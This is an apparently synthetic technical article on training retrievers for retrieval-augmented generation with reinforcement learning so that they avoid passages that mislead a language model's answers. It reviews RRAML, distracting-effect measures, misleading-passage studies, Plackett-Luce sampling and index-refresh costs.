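# Training a retriever by reinforcement learning to keep damaging documents away from a language model

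## Retrieval, wrong answers and the proposal to train the retriever

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions using passages fetched from a document collection. A retriever scores passages against the question and returns the highest-scoring ones. A language model, called the generator, then reads the question and those passages and writes the answer. This gives the model access to information missing from its training data, such as a company's private files or last week's news. It also makes the answer depend on what the retriever returned, and a bad passage can lead the model to give a false answer to a question it would otherwise have got right.

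One possible remedy is to train the retriever by reinforcement learning. The retriever picks passages, the generator uses them to answer, and the answer receives a score. Training then makes the picks that led to good answers more likely. This approach is attractive here because it doesn't require changing the generator.

### From question to answer

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method under this name, and its pipeline is still a good guide to the basic version. For example, a user might ask, "What is the record for the fastest mile run on a track?"

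Most of the work happens before anyone asks. Software cuts the documents into short passages; Lewis and colleagues cut a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million pieces of 100 words each. A neural network called an encoder then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. When the question arrives, a second encoder turns it into a list of the same length. The retriever's score for a question $q$ and a passage $d$ is the inner product of the two lists:

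$$s(q,d) = E_Q(q)\cdot E_D(d)$$

To score a passage, the retriever multiplies its embedding by the question's, number by number, and adds up the results. In an invented example, the mile question has the embedding (0.9, 0.4, 0.1), a passage on car speed records has (0.8, 0.5, 0.3) and a passage on middle-distance runners has (0.7, 0.3, 0.6). The car passage scores 0.72 + 0.20 + 0.03 = 0.95 and the running passage 0.81, so the car passage ranks first. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and an index finds the highest scores approximately, without comparing the question with all 21 million passages.

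The retriever returns the $k$ highest-scoring passages, the "top-k". Lewis and colleagues used five or ten during training. In the simplest current systems, software pastes these passages and the question into a single prompt, and the generator writes its answer from that. (Lewis and colleagues ran their generator on each passage separately and combined the resulting probabilities.)

On Natural Questions, a test set of real search queries, the RAG system matched the reference answer 44.5% of the time. A language model answering from memory alone matched it 34.5% of the time, though it had 11 billion parameters and the RAG generator had only 400 million. The generator did not rely only on the retrieved passages, since it still got 11.8% of the questions right when no passage contained the answer.

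### Two kinds of wrong answer

The mile question comes from *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023), which uses it to show a retrieval failure. The retriever fetches material on car racing, and the generator answers that the Hennessey Venom GT, a sports car, completed the fastest mile in 32 seconds. The answer fits the passage, but it is absurd because the question is about runners.

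A different error occurs in another of their examples, where the question is which university the discoverer of penicillin graduated from. The retriever finds a passage on Alexander Fleming's discovery that doesn't mention his education, but the generator still answers "Oxford University". In a third example, the passage places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the generator's summary places it in the "mountain ranges".

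People call all of these answers hallucinations, which hides a difference that matters for retrieval. The passages don't support the Fleming and Nile answers, but they do support the 32-second answer, which is false. *Faithfulness* usually means agreement with the supplied text, and *factuality* means agreement with the world. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) treats faithfulness as the opposite of hallucination, so the 32-second answer would not count as a hallucination under that definition. Huang and colleagues count both failures, as "faithfulness hallucination" and "factuality hallucination". The vocabulary has not settled. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists several overlapping schemes, though *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) still uses the factuality–faithfulness pair.

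That last paper gives an example in which the two differ because a fact changed. A model answers that 19 EU member states use the euro, and the benchmark marks this as a factual error because the right number is 20. But 19 was correct until Croatia adopted the euro in 2023. If a retriever returned a page from 2022, a generator that followed it faithfully would make the same mistake.

The wider sense of hallucination is more useful for choosing passages. It covers any false answer stated as fact, including one copied faithfully from a false or misread passage. Choosing better passages most directly reduces these copied errors. If the running passage replaces the car passage, the same faithful generator gives a runner's time. Better passages have a weaker effect on unsupported answers. A passage about Fleming's education might have removed the need to guess, but no retriever can fix the Nile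 error, because the passage was already correct and the generator misreported it.

### Why relevance is the wrong target

The similarity calculation does not use the answer. The encoders that produce the scores usually learn by contrastive learning, which raises the score of a "positive" passage that belongs to the question relative to "negative" passages that do not. What the retriever learns therefore depends on the criteria for labelling a passage positive.

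Usually the reason was topical relevance, meaning that the passage and question share a subject. *Beyond Relevance* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) traces the history of this choice. In 1971 the information scientist William Cooper separated relevance from utility, a document's actual usefulness to the person searching. Utility depends on the person's situation and is hard to observe, while annotators can judge relevance fairly easily, so relevance became the standard target. Search engines approximated utility from clicks and the time people spent on a page. Utility is easier to measure with a generator, because one can supply a passage and check whether it helped the generator answer.

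Older methods of training retrievers do not use this signal. *Bridging the Semantic-Utility Gap in Multimodal RAG via Generator-in-the-Loop Alignment* (2026) describes their objective as "decoupled from whether the retrieved context actually helps". The objective can be closer to usefulness than this suggests. Lewis and colleagues started from a retriever trained to find passages containing the answers to known questions, and containing the answer is a much better sign of usefulness than sharing a topic. Still, the generator can fail to produce the answer even when the passage contains it.

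In *Optimizing Retrieval for RAG via Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou and Chen (2025) measured whether a range of retrievers found a passage containing the answer and whether the generator then answered correctly. The two measures generally rose together on question-answering tasks, but not on other tasks. On PubHealth, which asks for verdicts on health claims, an older retriever led to better results than a state-of-the-art one despite weaker search scores. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the best results came from a retriever that had not been trained on labelled pairs.

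They also found that 77% of Natural Questions queries could be answered using at least one of the retrievers, while the best single retriever managed 43%. The higher figure counts a question as answered if any retriever led to the right answer, but a working system cannot tell in advance which one will. With several attempts per question, a few right answers will also come by luck. Still, the result shows that the collection already held much of the evidence that the best single retriever missed.

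*Less is More for RAG* (2026) better isolates the effect. Across 2,724 Natural Questions queries, it kept the generator and its prompt fixed and changed only which of five retrieved passages reached the generator, and in what order. Relevance scores were an unreliable guide to answer quality, especially when the generator could receive more than one passage.

### Generators that users cannot retrain

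Another way to fix the mismatch is to train the retriever and the generator together. Lewis and colleagues did this by raising the probability of the correct answer $y$, which they computed as a sum over the retrieved passages:

$$p(y\mid q)\approx\sum_{d\,\in\,\text{top-}k} p_\eta(d\mid q)\;p_\theta(y\mid q,d)$$

Here $\eta$ stands for the retriever's parameters and $\theta$ for the generator's. The first factor is the probability of picking passage $d$, and the second is the probability that the generator produces the right answer after reading it. Raising the sum shifts retrieval towards passages that make the right answer likely, and adjusts the generator at the same time. This training needs no passage labels, but it does need access to the generator's weights.

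A frozen generator has weights that do not change during training, either by choice or because changing them costs too much. A black-box generator is more restrictive because users can reach it only through an API and cannot see its weights or gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight affects the error.

Many of the strongest models are black boxes in this sense, and OpenAI, one of the largest providers, has been reducing access to retraining. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job lost the ability to start one on May 7, 2026, and the remaining active customers lose it on January 6, 2027. Anthropic's *Glossary* states that the Claude API does not offer fine-tuning, though it invites interested customers to ask. By contrast, Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a service that lets customers fine-tune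 models on their own data with a few lines of code, where they once needed an infrastructure team and their own GPUs. Such a service can only fine-tune models whose weights its operator can obtain.

### Learning from the answer alone

Reinforcement learning requires less of the generator than joint training does. A *policy* is a rule that gives each possible choice a probability. Here the policy is the retriever, and the choices are sets or lists of passages. An *action* is one choice, made for one question. A *reward* is a number that scores the action's outcome, and training tries to raise the average reward. The *environment* is everything that turns the action into an outcome. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning for History-Aware Dense Retriever in RAG* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) treats both the language model and the document collection as part of the environment.

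In the mile example, suppose the policy gives the car passage a probability of 0.6 and the running passage 0.4, so over many tries it picks each some of the time. The car passage leads to the answer "32 seconds" and a reward of 0, while the running passage leads to the right time and a reward of 1. Training then shifts probability towards the running passage. Policy-gradient algorithms can make that shift from the rewards and the retriever's probabilities, with no gradient from the generator.

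### RRAML

In July 2023, Bacciu, Cuconasu and colleagues proposed applying this idea to language models behind an API. Their paper, *RRAML* (Reinforced Retrieval Augmented Machine Learning), considers a user who has more data than fits in a prompt, pays for every prompt, and cannot fine-tune the model. Their example is a company that wants to staff a new project using its employee list, project histories and written performance reviews. The retriever has to return a usable part of this data, perhaps leaving out very old projects and employees who are already overloaded.

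The system takes a task description (such as "Question Answering"), a query and a database, and passes them through four components:

1. A generative language model acts as prompt writer. It turns the task description and the query into instructions.
2. The retriever searches the database with the query and returns a "support set", the data that answer the query or contribute to an answer.
3. The prompt aggregator joins the instructions to the support set. With two support sets it may split the prompt and attach one to each part.
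4. The reasoner, which is the generator under another name, receives the finished prompt and writes the response.

Training changes the prompt writer and the retriever, while the reasoner stays a black box. Bacciu and colleagues expect users to be able to swap the reasoner freely for another, which looks optimistic. Zhang and colleagues point out in their tutorial on relevance that the same evidence can be more useful to one model than to another, so a retriever tuned to one reasoner's rewards may lose some of its advantage with a different one.

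The reward comes from the similarity between the reasoner's output and an expected output, and a separately trained reward model can estimate it. When a task has no clear expected output, users, crowd workers or a company's own experts judge the result. The retriever also receives a penalty when its choices lead the reasoner to hallucinate, "for example by adding damaging documents". A damaging document is a retrieved passage that makes the answer worse than it would be without that passage.

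This penalty is the most distinctive part of the proposal and the least developed. Bacciu and colleagues give no formula for it and no test for whether a hallucination has occurred, let alone whether a particular document caused it. The prompt writer makes the cause harder to identify because it learns from the same score as the retriever. A wrong answer could result from the instructions or the passages, and the score alone does not distinguish between them.

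The choice of algorithm is also unsettled. Bacciu and colleagues name Deep Q-Networks (DQN) in the method section but point to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) in the introduction and related-work section. DQN learns to estimate the future reward of each available action and takes the action with the highest estimate, while PPO adjusts the policy's probabilities directly. The choice matters because DQN in its usual form suits tasks with few possible actions, such as a video game with a handful of joystick moves. A retriever that picks an ordered list of five passages from 21 million has about $4\times10^{36}$ possible actions, and Bacciu and colleagues do not explain how they would reduce that number.

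RRAML followed an earlier attempt to tune a retriever for a black-box model. *REPLUG* (2023), from January of the same year, described training a retriever with a frozen language model as the scorer. That method needs the probability that the model assigns to the correct text, which an API may not provide. A reward computed from the written answer doesn't require that probability, which is the better argument for RRAML's design.

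Bacciu and colleagues report no experiments on RRAML, and their staffing example is hypothetical. They accurately call the paper a "research agenda", but they also write that RRAML "proves to be effective in many applications", which the paper does not show.

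## How a retrieved passage damages an answer

RRAML proposed penalising a retriever for damaging documents but did not specify how to identify them. The direct test is to compare the generator's answers with and without the passage, so whether a passage is damaging depends on the question and the generator as well as the passage. The page on car speed records, for example, would do no harm if the question were about cars.

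Few studies run that comparison for every passage. Most sort passages into kinds or measure something easier, so their figures are not always comparable.

### Kinds of passage

*The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) uses the question of what colour Napoléon's horse was to illustrate how passages differ. A supporting passage gives the colour. A random passage, drawn from anywhere in the collection, has nothing to do with the question. A distracting passage is on topic but lacks the answer, and it can still prompt the generator to give an answer. The paper's example describes a horse belonging to Joséphine de Beauharnais, Napoléon's first wife.

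A generator given a passage about Joséphine's horse may output that it cannot answer (abstention), or it may give the colour of the wrong horse. In the second case the passage is misleading as well as distracting, because it led to a specific wrong answer. Misleading passages can be entirely accurate, such as a correct description of Joséphine's horse or a page from 2022 that correctly gives the number of countries then using the euro.

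### From useless to harmful

Evaluations of search engines usually give an irrelevant result a value of zero. Two papers presented at the same conference in July 2022 considered results whose value is negative. In *On the Role of Relevance in Natural Language Processing Tasks* (2022), Sauchuk and colleagues pointed out that the reader of search results is now often another program. They showed on two language tasks that spurious or irrelevant documents caused the model reading them to make errors, and argued that a search system has to balance finding relevant documents against keeping noise out.

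Carmel, Cohen and colleagues, in *IR Evaluation and Learning in the Presence of Forbidden Documents* (2022), put a number on the harm. Their "forbidden documents" are things a searcher should never see, such as spam reviews. A standard score for a ranked list, discounted cumulative gain, adds up the values $v_i$ of the documents and gives less weight to those further down:

$$\mathrm{DCG}=\sum_{i}\frac{v_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

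Suppose a good document has a value of 2 and a forbidden one −1. A list with the good document first and the forbidden one second scores 2 − 0.63 = 1.37, while the good document alone scores 2. If the forbidden document had a value of 0, both lists would score 2, and a system would gain nothing by removing it. The official scoring of the TREC web-search evaluations had this flaw because it converted negative labels to zero. Negative values also let an empty list, which scores 0, beat a bad one.

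Carmel and colleagues were concerned with human searchers, for whom spam is unwelcome whatever the question. The passages that harm a language model's answers vary with the question, so finding them requires checking those answers. *Detrimental Contexts in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2023) tested a model that read up to 100 retrieved passages. It added the passages one at a time from the top of the list and counted a passage as damaging if adding it turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Removing such passages could have raised accuracy by at least 9 percentage points. But finding them required knowing the right answers, so this is an estimate of what better selection could gain, and a working retriever would gain less.

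*Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (2025) combines the two ideas in a score for a whole list of passages. Each passage has a utility for the language model, positive if it is relevant and negative if it is distracting. The score is the sum of these utilities, weighted by position and then mapped to the range from 0 to 1.

### Random and distracting passages

Cuconasu and colleagues tested how different kinds of passages affect accuracy. They gave small language models a question from Natural Questions with its "gold" passage, the one the dataset pairs with the question, and then added other passages. Accuracy fell when they added distracting passages, which were the retriever's highest-ranked passages that lacked the answer. Random passages unexpectedly raised accuracy in some cases, by up to 35%.

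Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) reproduced both results in *The Powerless Noise*. With the gold passage placed just before the question, Llama-2-7B answered 56.5% of questions correctly. Adding one distracting passage cut this to 42.8%, while adding fourteen random passages raised it slightly, to 58.7%.

The benefit of random passages came mostly from the test's settings. The original prompt asked for at most five tokens (words or pieces of words), and the software cut every answer off at fifteen tokens. With these settings, the newer Llama 3 got only 14.6% of questions right when given the gold passage alone, because 73.6% of its outputs were placeholder text, such as a row of underscores. Adding twelve random passages disrupted this pattern and raised accuracy to 68.7%.

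Random passages have little effect in practice, good or bad. When Mazuryk and colleagues switched to the models' proper chat format, a plainer instruction and a limit of 100 tokens, Llama 3 scored 87.0% with the gold passage alone and 85.1% with fourteen random passages added. The other four models lost between 0.2 and 2.6 points. A second wording of the instruction gave similar results, except that Qwen2.5 still gained about two points from the random passages.

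They did not repeat the test of distracting passages with the better settings. Those settings raised Llama 2's accuracy with the gold passage alone by about 20 points, so the 14-point loss from a single distractor may also be partly an artefact of the original settings.

### Measuring distraction

Calling every on-topic passage without an answer "distracting" hides large differences between them. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, replaced the label with a number. Their prompt gives the model a question and one passage that lacks the answer. It tells the model to answer from the passage, to avoid using its own knowledge and to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage does not contain the answer. The distracting effect (DE) of passage $p$ for question $q$ is the probability that the model fails to abstain:

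$$\mathrm{DE}_q(p)=1-P(\text{NO-RESPONSE}\mid q,p)$$

If the model gives "NO-RESPONSE" a probability of 0.15, the passage has a DE of 0.85. The calculation takes little compute because the model does not have to generate any text. Amiraz and colleagues took the probability of the first token of "NO-RESPONSE" after a single pass through the prompt. They had already used another model to remove passages that stated or implied the right answer, since a high score for those would not be a concern.

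A passage counts as "weak" if its DE is below 0.2 and "hard" if its DE is above 0.8. For Llama-3.1-8B, 72% of the scores fell in these two ranges, so the model usually had a fairly strong tendency either to answer or to abstain.

In one experiment, a question asked which film has the song "On the Road Again", and the right answer was *Honeysuckle Rose*. A language model wrote a distracting passage describing a popular but mistaken belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. The small model Falcon-3-3B received the correct passage followed by this one and answered "Smokey and the Bandit II", even though the distracting passage calls the belief a misconception. With a different distractor, about other Willie Nelson songs in films, it answered correctly.

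Ordinary retrieved passages can be worse. Another question was when the anime series *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network. The correct answer is April 2005. The retriever returned a passage about a later English dub by Funimation, which the channel began showing on 29 September 2007. Nothing in the passage identifies this as the first broadcast. The passage still had a DE of 1.0 for all seven models in the study, and Llama-3.2-3B gave the 2007 date even when the correct passage was also in its prompt.

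Amiraz and colleagues also had a language model write four kinds of distractors. Some discussed a related topic, some described a hypothetical situation with a different answer, some mentioned a wrong answer to deny it, and some offered a wrong answer as only a possibility. On average, those that offered a wrong answer as a possibility were the most distracting, and those on a related topic were the least. Passages from ordinary retrieval were among the most distracting, especially after a reranker (a model that reorders the retriever's candidates) had sorted them.

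A high DE would matter less if the generator recovered as soon as it saw the right passage. To test this, Amiraz and colleagues paired the gold passage with one distractor, tried both orders and averaged the results. The table gives the percentage of Natural Questions that each model answered correctly and the points it lost to each kind of distractor, with the worst-affected model first:

| Model | Gold passage only | With a hard distractor | Lost to a hard distractor | Lost to a weak distractor |
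|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9 | 69.4 | 11.5 | 5.4 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5 | 67.1 | 11.4 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6 | 71.5 | 11.1 | 3.2 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1 | 73.3 | 10.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4 | 73.7 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 73.9 | 6.7 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 75.2 | 5.9 | 1.0 |

Hard distractors damaged every model's answers much more than weak ones did. This is good evidence that DE measures a real effect, because the score is computed from a prompt without the gold passage, yet it predicts damage when that passage is present.

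The loss is probably larger when no passage contains the answer. A separate test on TriviaQA gave Llama-3.1-8B five passages per question, none of which supported the correct answer. The model answered 39.8% of the questions correctly, and 68.9% after fine-tuning on hard distractors from Natural Questions. The fine-tuning did not add the trivia answers to the model, so many of them must already have been stored there. Before fine-tuning, the model gave other answers either because of the passages or because of the prompt's instruction to rely on them.

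DE is an imperfect measure of damage because it counts any answer, right or wrong. A model that ignores the instruction to abstain and answers correctly from memory gets a high score. Falcon-3-3B often failed to abstain whatever the passage contained, so its scores were high almost everywhere. Amiraz and colleagues therefore recommend using DE to compare passages for the same question, where a model's tendency to answer regardless affects all the scores alike. Calculating DE also requires a token probability, which may not be available from a black-box generator.

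### Do different models share the same distractors?

RRAML is designed to let generators be swapped freely, which is easier if the same passages distract them. Amiraz and colleagues found high rank correlations between different models' DE scores, meaning that the models ranked passages in much the same order from least to most distracting. They conclude that distraction is "an intrinsic characteristic of the passage itself".

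Passages can rank in the same order of distraction for two models and still distract one far more often than the other. The *Smokey and the Bandit II* passage had a distracting effect (DE) of 1.0 for Falcon-3-3B, 0.31 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B. A retriever trained to avoid one model's distractors would probably help another model too, but it might also discard passages that a stronger model could handle without being distracted.

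### Why better retrieval can bring worse distractors

A better retriever finds more supporting passages, but the unhelpful passages it still returns tend to be more distracting. Amiraz and colleagues compared the average distracting effect (DE) of passages without an answer at each rank. It was highest at the top of the list and fell steadily further down. Adding a reranker raised the average further among the top five.

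A passage without the answer ranks highly only if it closely resembles one that has it, with the right names, kind of date and vocabulary. The generator relies on much the same features to assess whether a passage answers the question, so such a passage can mislead it. A stricter retriever removes passages that are obviously off topic, leaving the errors that are hardest to spot.

Hsu, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *LODESTAR*, measured how many of the top ten retrieved passages were misleading, using about 1,000 questions from each of five datasets. The share was 20.3% with Contriever, an older retriever trained without labelled pairs, and 28.9% with the stronger retriever bge-m3. Adding the reranker Qwen3-Reranker-8B to bge-m3 raised it to 35.0%. The share rose in all five datasets, and it rose most on EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions about particular people, places and things,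 from 22.3% with Contriever to 45.6% with bge-m3 and the reranker.

Many questions have only a few supporting passages in the whole collection. Once a good retriever has found those, it fills the rest of its ten places with near misses. Its ranking still helps a great deal, so the damage from near misses is no reason to go back to a weaker retriever. Hsu and colleagues scored answers by F1, which measures the overlap in words with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.33 when the generator read one of bge-m3's ten passages at random, 0.48 when it read the top-ranked passage, and 0.73 when it read whichever passage turned out best in hindsight. A better choice among the passages already retrieved could therefore raise the average from 0.48 to at most 0.73.

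The labels behind these percentages differ from DE. A passage counts as misleading only if two large language models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, independently judge it misleading. It counts as supporting if the generator, given only that passage, produces an answer that exactly matches a reference answer. Passages that meet neither test are neutral, as are the rare ones that meet both.

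DE therefore measures how one particular generator reacts to a passage, on a continuous scale, without checking whether its answer is wrong. The misleading label is a yes-or-no judgment of the passage by two other models. A careful generator might abstain on a passage that both judges call misleading. Hsu and colleagues write that between 20.3% and 35.0% of the candidates "mislead the frozen respondent", their term for the generator, but the judges' verdicts alone are not enough to show this. The verdicts seem reasonably consistent. The two judges' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.675 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and in a separate audit a third model agreed with their shared verdict 96% of the time.

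### Confidently wrong answers

A generator that became hesitant after reading a misleading passage would give a useful warning. The system could discard uncertain answers and try other passages. Hsu and colleagues tested this idea using entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

$$H=-\sum_{t}p_t\ln p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the generator gives to token $t$ as the first token of its answer. The entropy is 1.39 nats if four tokens are equally likely, but 0.13 nats if one token has a probability of 0.97 and another has 0.03.

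Llama-3.1-8B was slightly more certain after reading misleading passages than after reading others. Its mean entropy was 1.22 nats on misleading passages and 1.33 on all others, roughly equivalent to an even choice among 3.4 and 3.8 tokens respectively. In one example, the entropy was 0.0013 on a misleading passage and 0.0021 on a supporting one, so the generator was almost completely sure of both answers.

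Hsu and colleagues then had the generator answer from each of the ten passages in turn and kept the answer with the lowest entropy. This rule chose a misleading passage 30.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for a random choice. It did worse than chance on three of the datasets, about the same on TriviaQA and better on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions.

They conclude that misleading passages push entropy down. The averages support a weaker claim, because "all the others" includes neutral passages, many of which give the generator nothing to answer with and so probably leave it uncertain. A comparison with supporting passages alone could look different. Confidence is not useless either, since the lowest-entropy rule raised the average F1 from 0.48 to 0.51 compared with always using the top-ranked passage. It helps to avoid passages that leave the generator with no idea. But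 it offers almost no protection against a passage with a plausible wrong answer, and detecting those takes some outside check on whether the answer is true. (LODESTAR itself tries to repair the signal with a sentence added to the prompt.)

### Passages that are incomplete

Some passages say nothing false and point to no wrong answer but leave out part of what the question needs. Their effect depends on whether the generator abstains, fills the gap correctly from memory or guesses. The passage about Alexander Fleming's discovery led a generator to guess "Oxford University". Amiraz and colleagues give another example, in which the question is when a car first had an airbag. The retrieved passage mentions the Porsche 944 Turbo, which in 1987 became the first car with driver and passenger airbags as standard equipment. Qwen-2.5-7B answered "1987", although cars first had airbags in the 1970s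 and the prompt also contained a passage with that information.

Generators often cope better with missing text than with distracting passages. *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (2026) studied the effect of shortening a long text before anyone knows which questions will follow. With one method of shortening, 96% of the questions lost at least one sentence of their evidence, but the accuracy of the model gpt-6-luna fell only from 89% with the full text to 67%. This suggests that a model can often still answer correctly when a sentence of evidence is missing. The study did not test retrieval, however, and a shortened version of the right text is probably less distracting than a passage about something similar.

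A retriever has to handle misleading and incomplete passages differently. Removing a misleading passage, such as the one about Joséphine's horse, can let the language model abstain or answer correctly from memory again. If a passage contains only half of the evidence for a question, removing it usually makes the answer worse, and it is better to add the other half.

### Are newer models still distracted?

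Most of the models in these experiments are small or old, and larger models resist distraction better. In tests by Amiraz and colleagues, a hard distractor lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score by 5.9 points and Llama-3.2-3B's by 11.1. The larger model's advantage is probably greater than this difference, because fewer passages distract it to begin with.

Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, tested three more recent commercial models. They took 270 questions about 85 long documents, such as research papers and financial reports, and gave each model the source document alone or together with two or four others. In one version the extra documents were look-alikes, on the same topic but without the answer. In the other they were unrelated documents of about the same length, to separate the effect of the topic from that of having more to read. With four extra documents, the percentages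 of correct answers were:

| Model | Source alone | With four look-alikes | With four unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3 | 70.7 | 74.8 |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4 | 68.2 | 70.7 |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3 | 72.6 | 71.1 |

Look-alike documents lowered the scores of gpt-5-mini and grok-4.3 by about six points each, and both drops are statistically significant. Gemini-3.5-flash's score barely changed. Gpt-5-mini is the only model for which there is good evidence that look-alikes did more harm than unrelated documents, and even there the difference is about four points, or eleven questions, from a single run.

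So distraction has not disappeared in newer models, though it varies a lot between them. Stronger models than these three are now available and may do better. But Luo and colleagues chose their look-alikes by topic, without checking which ones were likely to mislead a model, so their test is easier in that respect than one using only hard distractors. They also told the models to reply "Not answerable" when the documents lacked the answer, and marked every such reply wrong because the source document always contained it. Some of the lost points may therefore come from abstentions, which do less harm than false answers.

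## The retriever as a policy that samples passages

A retriever that always returns its highest-scoring passages gets no feedback on whether others would work better. In the mile example, the car passage scores 0.95 and the running passage 0.81. If the generator receives one passage per question, it receives the car passage on every attempt, answers "32 seconds" and earns a reward of 0. The running passage would lead to a reward of 1, but the retriever never returns it, so training never includes that reward.

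A fixed ranking makes the same choice every time, so it also gives a policy-gradient algorithm no probabilities to adjust. If the car passage's score falls to 0.94, the passage still comes first and the reward stays the same. *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with a retriever that finds background material for machine translation.

Sampling solves both problems. The retriever draws passages at random, with higher-scoring passages more likely to be drawn, so the running passage sometimes reaches the generator. Each draw also has a probability that training can change. According to *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026), a 2024 system called ROPG-RL already worked this way. It sampled one document from a fixed set of candidates and used the score of a frozen language model's output as the reward.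 HARR (History-Aware Reinforced Retriever), which Zhang and colleagues built for their paper on reinforcement fine-tuning, samples ordered lists of passages and handles questions that need several searches.

### From scores to probabilities

HARR keeps the usual similarity score $s(q,d)$ and converts it into a probability with a softmax:

$$p(d\mid q)=\frac{\exp\big(s(q,d)/\alpha\big)}{\sum_{d'}\exp\big(s(q,d')/\alpha\big)}$$

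The temperature $\alpha$ controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. With only the car and running passages to choose from, a temperature of about 0.35 gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. At 0.05, the value HARR uses, the probabilities are 0.94 and 0.06. At 0.01, the retriever picks the car passage in all but about one draw in a million, which is effectively a fixed ranking.

Generators usually receive several passages. HARR draws the first, removes it from the candidates, recalculates the probabilities of the rest and draws again until it has $k$ passages. This procedure is the Plackett-Luce model, which *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (2026) describes as the general choice for ranking policies. The probability of an ordered list is the product of the probabilities of its draws:

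$$\pi(d_1,\dots,d_k\mid q)=\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\exp\big(s(q,d_i)/\alpha\big)}{\sum_{d\,\in\,\mathcal{D}\setminus\{d_1,\dots,d_{i-1}\}}\exp\big(s(q,d)/\alpha\big)}$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the document collection. Suppose it holds a third passage, on how officials time track races, with a score of 0.75. At a temperature of 0.05, the car passage comes first with probability 0.93. Once the car passage is removed, the running passage comes next with probability 0.77, so the list "car, running" has a probability of 0.93 × 0.77 ≈ 0.71. The reverse order has a probability of 0.055.

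A program can draw the whole list at once. It divides each score by the temperature, adds a separate random number to each result, sorts the passages and keeps the first $k$. Each random number is $-\ln(-\ln u)$, where $u$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In the mile example, the car passage starts at 19 and the running passage at 16.2. If $u$ is 0.3 for the car passage and 0.97 for the running passage, the totals are 18.8 and 19.7, so the running passage comes first. *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (2019) calls this the Gumbel-top-k trick. *Computationally Efficient Optimization of Plackett-Luce Ranking Models for Relevance and Fairness* (2021) notes that it makes sampling a ranking about as fast as sorting one.

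The number of possible actions is the number of ordered lists of $k$ passages:

$$|\mathcal{A}|=\frac{|\mathcal{D}|!}{(|\mathcal{D}|-k)!}$$

There are about $9\times10^{21}$ ordered lists of three passages from a collection of 21 million. RRAML left open how to handle so many possible lists. A Plackett-Luce policy needs only one score per passage and can calculate the probability of any list from those scores.

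### A pool of thirty candidates

The calculation still takes too much computation, because every denominator adds up scores for the entire collection. HARR therefore samples only from the 30 passages with the highest current scores. With $k=3$, this leaves 30 × 29 × 28 = 24,360 possible lists.

Zhang and colleagues present this candidate pool as an approximation that saves computation, but it also greatly changes the policy. If the best passage scores 0.5 more than each of 21 million others, then at a temperature of 0.05 each of the others has only 1/22,000 of the best passage's weight. But together they have about 950 times its weight, so a sampler without a pool would almost always return an irrelevant passage. With the pool, HARR explores only among plausible passages.

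The drawback is that the retriever can't choose passages outside the pool or learn how they affect the generator. If the running passage ranks 31st, it doesn't reach the generator, so no reward reflects its effect. It may enter the pool later, because HARR rebuilds the pool for each search and training on other questions can shift the scores, but no reward from the passage itself would have caused the change. *BRIDGE* (2026) has the same limitation because it restricts sampling to a fixed set of top candidates when deriving its training rule.

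Sampling from a pool therefore best suits a retriever that already finds good passages but ranks them badly. This seems common, judging by the gap Hsu and colleagues found between the top-ranked passage and the best of the ten retrieved.

### Stale indexes

Training makes the precomputed index of passage embeddings stale. When the document encoder changes, the stored embeddings still come from its older version, and the new question embeddings no longer match them properly.

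The direct remedy is to embed every passage again. *REALM* (2020), an early system that trained a retriever together with a language model, did this in the background every several hundred training steps. Longer gaps between refreshes save computation but can make training unstable. In *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval* (2020), a slow refresh rate made training fluctuate. Refreshing every 5,000 batches smoothed it but required twice as many GPUs for embedding.

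*Atlas* (2022) estimated the cost of three remedies for a collection of 37 million passages:

- Embedding the whole collection again every 1,000 steps adds about 30% to the computation.
- Retrieving ten times as many passages as the language model will read, then embedding and reranking only those with the current encoder, adds about 10%. The old index still chooses which passages to rerank, so it may eventually need a full update.
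- Freezing the document encoder and training only the query encoder adds nothing, because the stored embeddings never go out of date.

*Atlas* also compared how well the resulting systems performed after training on few examples. The scores are averages over question answering, fact checking and dialogue:

| Retriever training | 64 examples | 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Both encoders, full index update | 44.1 | 51.7 |
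| Both encoders, top 100 reranked | 44.7 | 51.6 |
| Query encoder only | 45.7 | 51.0 |
| None | 41.1 | 48.3 |

Training only the query encoder gave most of the benefit and was the best option with 64 examples. With 1,024 examples, it scored slightly lower than a full update. The gap was larger on Natural Questions, where the scores were 44.9 and 47.0 respectively.

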